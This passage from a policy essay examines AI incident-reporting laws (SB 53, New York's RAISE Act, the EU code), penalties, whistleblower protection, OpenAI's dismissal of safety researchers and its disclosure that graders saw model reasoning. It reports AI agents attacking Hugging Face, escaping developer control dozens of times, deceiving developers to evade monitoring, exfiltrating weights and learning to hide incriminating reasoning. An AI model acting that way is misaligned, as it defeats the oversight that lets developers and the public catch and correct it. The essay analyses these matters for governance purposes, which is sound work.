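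None of these laws requires developers to publish coverage, flag rates or the share of planted transcripts that their monitoring catches. Their reporting rules mainly cover individual incidents, so how much a regulator learns depends on how the law defines an incident. Most of SB 53's definition requires a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

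The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached five customer data sets, but the attack triggered no duty to disclose under these rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Politico. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. In August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents.

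OpenAI proposed to count as reportable conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This would have covered the Hugging Face attack. It would not cover an agent that broke into its own developer's systems, altered its monitoring or sabotaged safety research, unless the agent also endangered an outsider's data. Outsiders are least likely to discover such incidents, so a reporting duty would be most useful in those cases.

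SB 53 does cover internal use, through the risk summaries that large developers normally send to the state every three months, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains. These summaries describe the company's own assessment but don't include the transcripts or test results behind it. The law exempts both the summaries and incident reports from public records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly account of the incidents reported to it. Until then, outsiders can't easily tell how many reports the state has received.

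New York's final law gives its regulator, the Department of Financial Services, more room to ask for detail. The department may consider further reporting or publication requirements, and large developers will fund the office that oversees them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. However, legislators removed the original bill's requirement that large developers hire outside auditors.

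The EU code gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days to report a serious breach of their own cybersecurity, including a model copying out its own weights, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days to report other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Under the AI Act, a company that hasn't signed must still report serious incidents "without undue delay". It is less clear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, because most of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market.

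The penalties in California and Europe also create very different incentives. If a company thinks there is a 5% chance that a regulator will discover an unreported incident, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation amounts to an expected fine of $50,000. For a company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover, the European maximum is €300 million, so the expected fine at the same odds is €15 million. A $1 million fine is small next to the cost of delaying a major model, so a developer in California probably has more to fear from publicity and lawsuits.

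Three federal proposals would go further than the state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Schiff's bill would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed as of early December 2026.

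### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have announced a fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and the RAISE Act isn't yet in force. The most detailed public accusation under SB 53 comes from the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes its argument. SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety framework but requires the developer to follow it. In its framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the reports on GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

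OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and pointed to assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, but those assessments don't include a category for loss of control. If a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted three violations, the fines could reach $3 million. The case also shows a weakness in the law's design, which lets a company reduce its legal exposure by promising less. The Midas Project would have had nothing to check if OpenAI's framework had been vaguer.

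In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and its aftermath. The suit alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both kinds of claim long predate SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models under close oversight when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. A company can face a lawsuit over what it publishes about its monitoring even if no law requires it to publish anything. The risk of a lawsuit discourages false claims, but it may also lead cautious lawyers to recommend saying less.

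According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. If both totals use the same definition, OpenAI's voluntary reports covered at most a third of the cases. The other incidents could be minor, or OpenAI could still have been investigating them. The California Department of Justice says OpenAI refused to give details of the full set and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. These are one side's allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

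The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. For two OpenAI entities and 80 incidents, that would be only $400,000 if the court counted each incident once, but it could be much more if the court counted each misleading statement or each customer who received one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order. These two remedies could cost OpenAI far more than the fines.

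### Employees as a source of detection

Employees can raise the chance of discovery, p in the formula, far above what a regulator could achieve with inspections. At Berkshire Power, for example, a contractor's disclosure ended the fraud after official audits had missed it. Suppose 30 people know about a hidden incident and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 45%. Adding a 5% chance of discovery by inspection brings the total to about 48%, so with a $1 million penalty the company would do better to report the incident itself at any charge up to about $480,000. If fear of dismissal halved each person's chance of reporting to 1%, the total would fall to about 30%. In reality colleagues influence one another, so one visible dismissal could silence many of them.

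Speaking up inside the company is often not enough. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 Democratic members of Congress, citing The New York Times, say that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly defended the pace of testing by pointing to the models' release dates. If the account is accurate, the warning reached people who could act on it but were also responsible for the schedule.

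SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The protection does not cover disclosures to journalists or safety organisations. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

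A good argument for this limit is that an employee can't be the only judge of which trade secrets or security details a private group should receive, and the group may have no duty to protect that information. But few government offices can yet interpret a month of agent transcripts, while evaluators such as METR can. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

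### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that OpenAI denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave few details. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident for Redwood Research. According to a Bloomberg report that Nolan cites, at least some of the sensitive information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

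The researchers gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required:

- **Korbak** was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter describes internal policies as "being developed in real time" and maintains that Korbak made every effort to follow them. Korbak has also said that OpenAI gave the way he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal.
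- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning fit for monitoring. By the letter's account, Balesni did this with the knowledge of board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. Wang asked the IT department to remove the access, later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

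All three denied having leaked a story about new, less monitorable model designs to The Information, a news site.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work, particularly if the rule is new or unclear. OpenAI had reason to worry about the disappearing messages, which leave no record of what its employees shared. The lack of a record also makes it harder for the researchers to prove that they shared nothing improper.

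Whichever account of the dismissals is right, other employees who don't know what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell assessors as little as possible. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Members of Congress asked Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, but a promise that broad would be hard to reconcile with any confidentiality rule. A written list of what employees may tell an accredited assessor, and through which channel, would be more useful because it would protect employees who stayed within it and make a real breach easier to prove. Apollo's later agreement with OpenAI did part of this by naming the employees Apollo's staff could talk to, but it also made contact much narrower.

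### A company that reported its own mistake

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI disclosed an error that outsiders would have had almost no chance of finding. The company has a policy against scoring a model's written reasoning in training, because the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, as Google's did. Using a new automated check, OpenAI found that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs. It listed the affected models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini versions, and said GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in its analyses but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

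OpenAI gave Redwood Research a draft before publication. In its review, Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis and estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. The first draft had left out information Redwood needed to evaluate key claims. OpenAI then added answers to all of Redwood's most important questions.

The remaining doubt is mostly about small effects. OpenAI had compared a grader that saw the reasoning with graders that did not, and found that they agreed about as often as two blind graders with slightly different instructions. But those blind graders might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison could miss an effect on 1% of scores, which could still matter in a very large training run. Redwood guessed that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. If graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% of it and this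 changed 1% of those scores, the error would have affected 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI knew the true size of the run but left it out because the figure is commercially sensitive.

OpenAI also cited experiments in which deliberate pressure on a model's reasoning did not change various features of that reasoning. All but one of them used more affected samples than any released model had. Redwood found this convincing for the features that OpenAI tested. But a feature that appears in one response in a thousand, such as a mention of a goal the developers didn't intend, might disappear under much weaker pressure, and no one would notice.

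Redwood pointed out how much its verdict depended on trust. The report looks very reasonable to a reader who gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but not at all convincing to one who assumes the worst about everything OpenAI left out. Redwood had a stake in the review, since it wants to do more of them, but it published its reasons, so others can check them.

The formula for self-reporting would have predicted that OpenAI would stay silent, because the error was very unlikely to be discovered. But OpenAI faced no obvious fine for admitting it, and its researchers had publicly committed to keeping reasoning readable. Anthropic had also already admitted to a similar error, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. Professional norms and a competitor's example can evidently lead to honest reports even when companies have little legal reason to make them.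 They probably work best when the news is tolerable, as it was here. Nobody outside OpenAI can know whether it would have published the same analysis if the damage had been severe and a major release had depended on the result.
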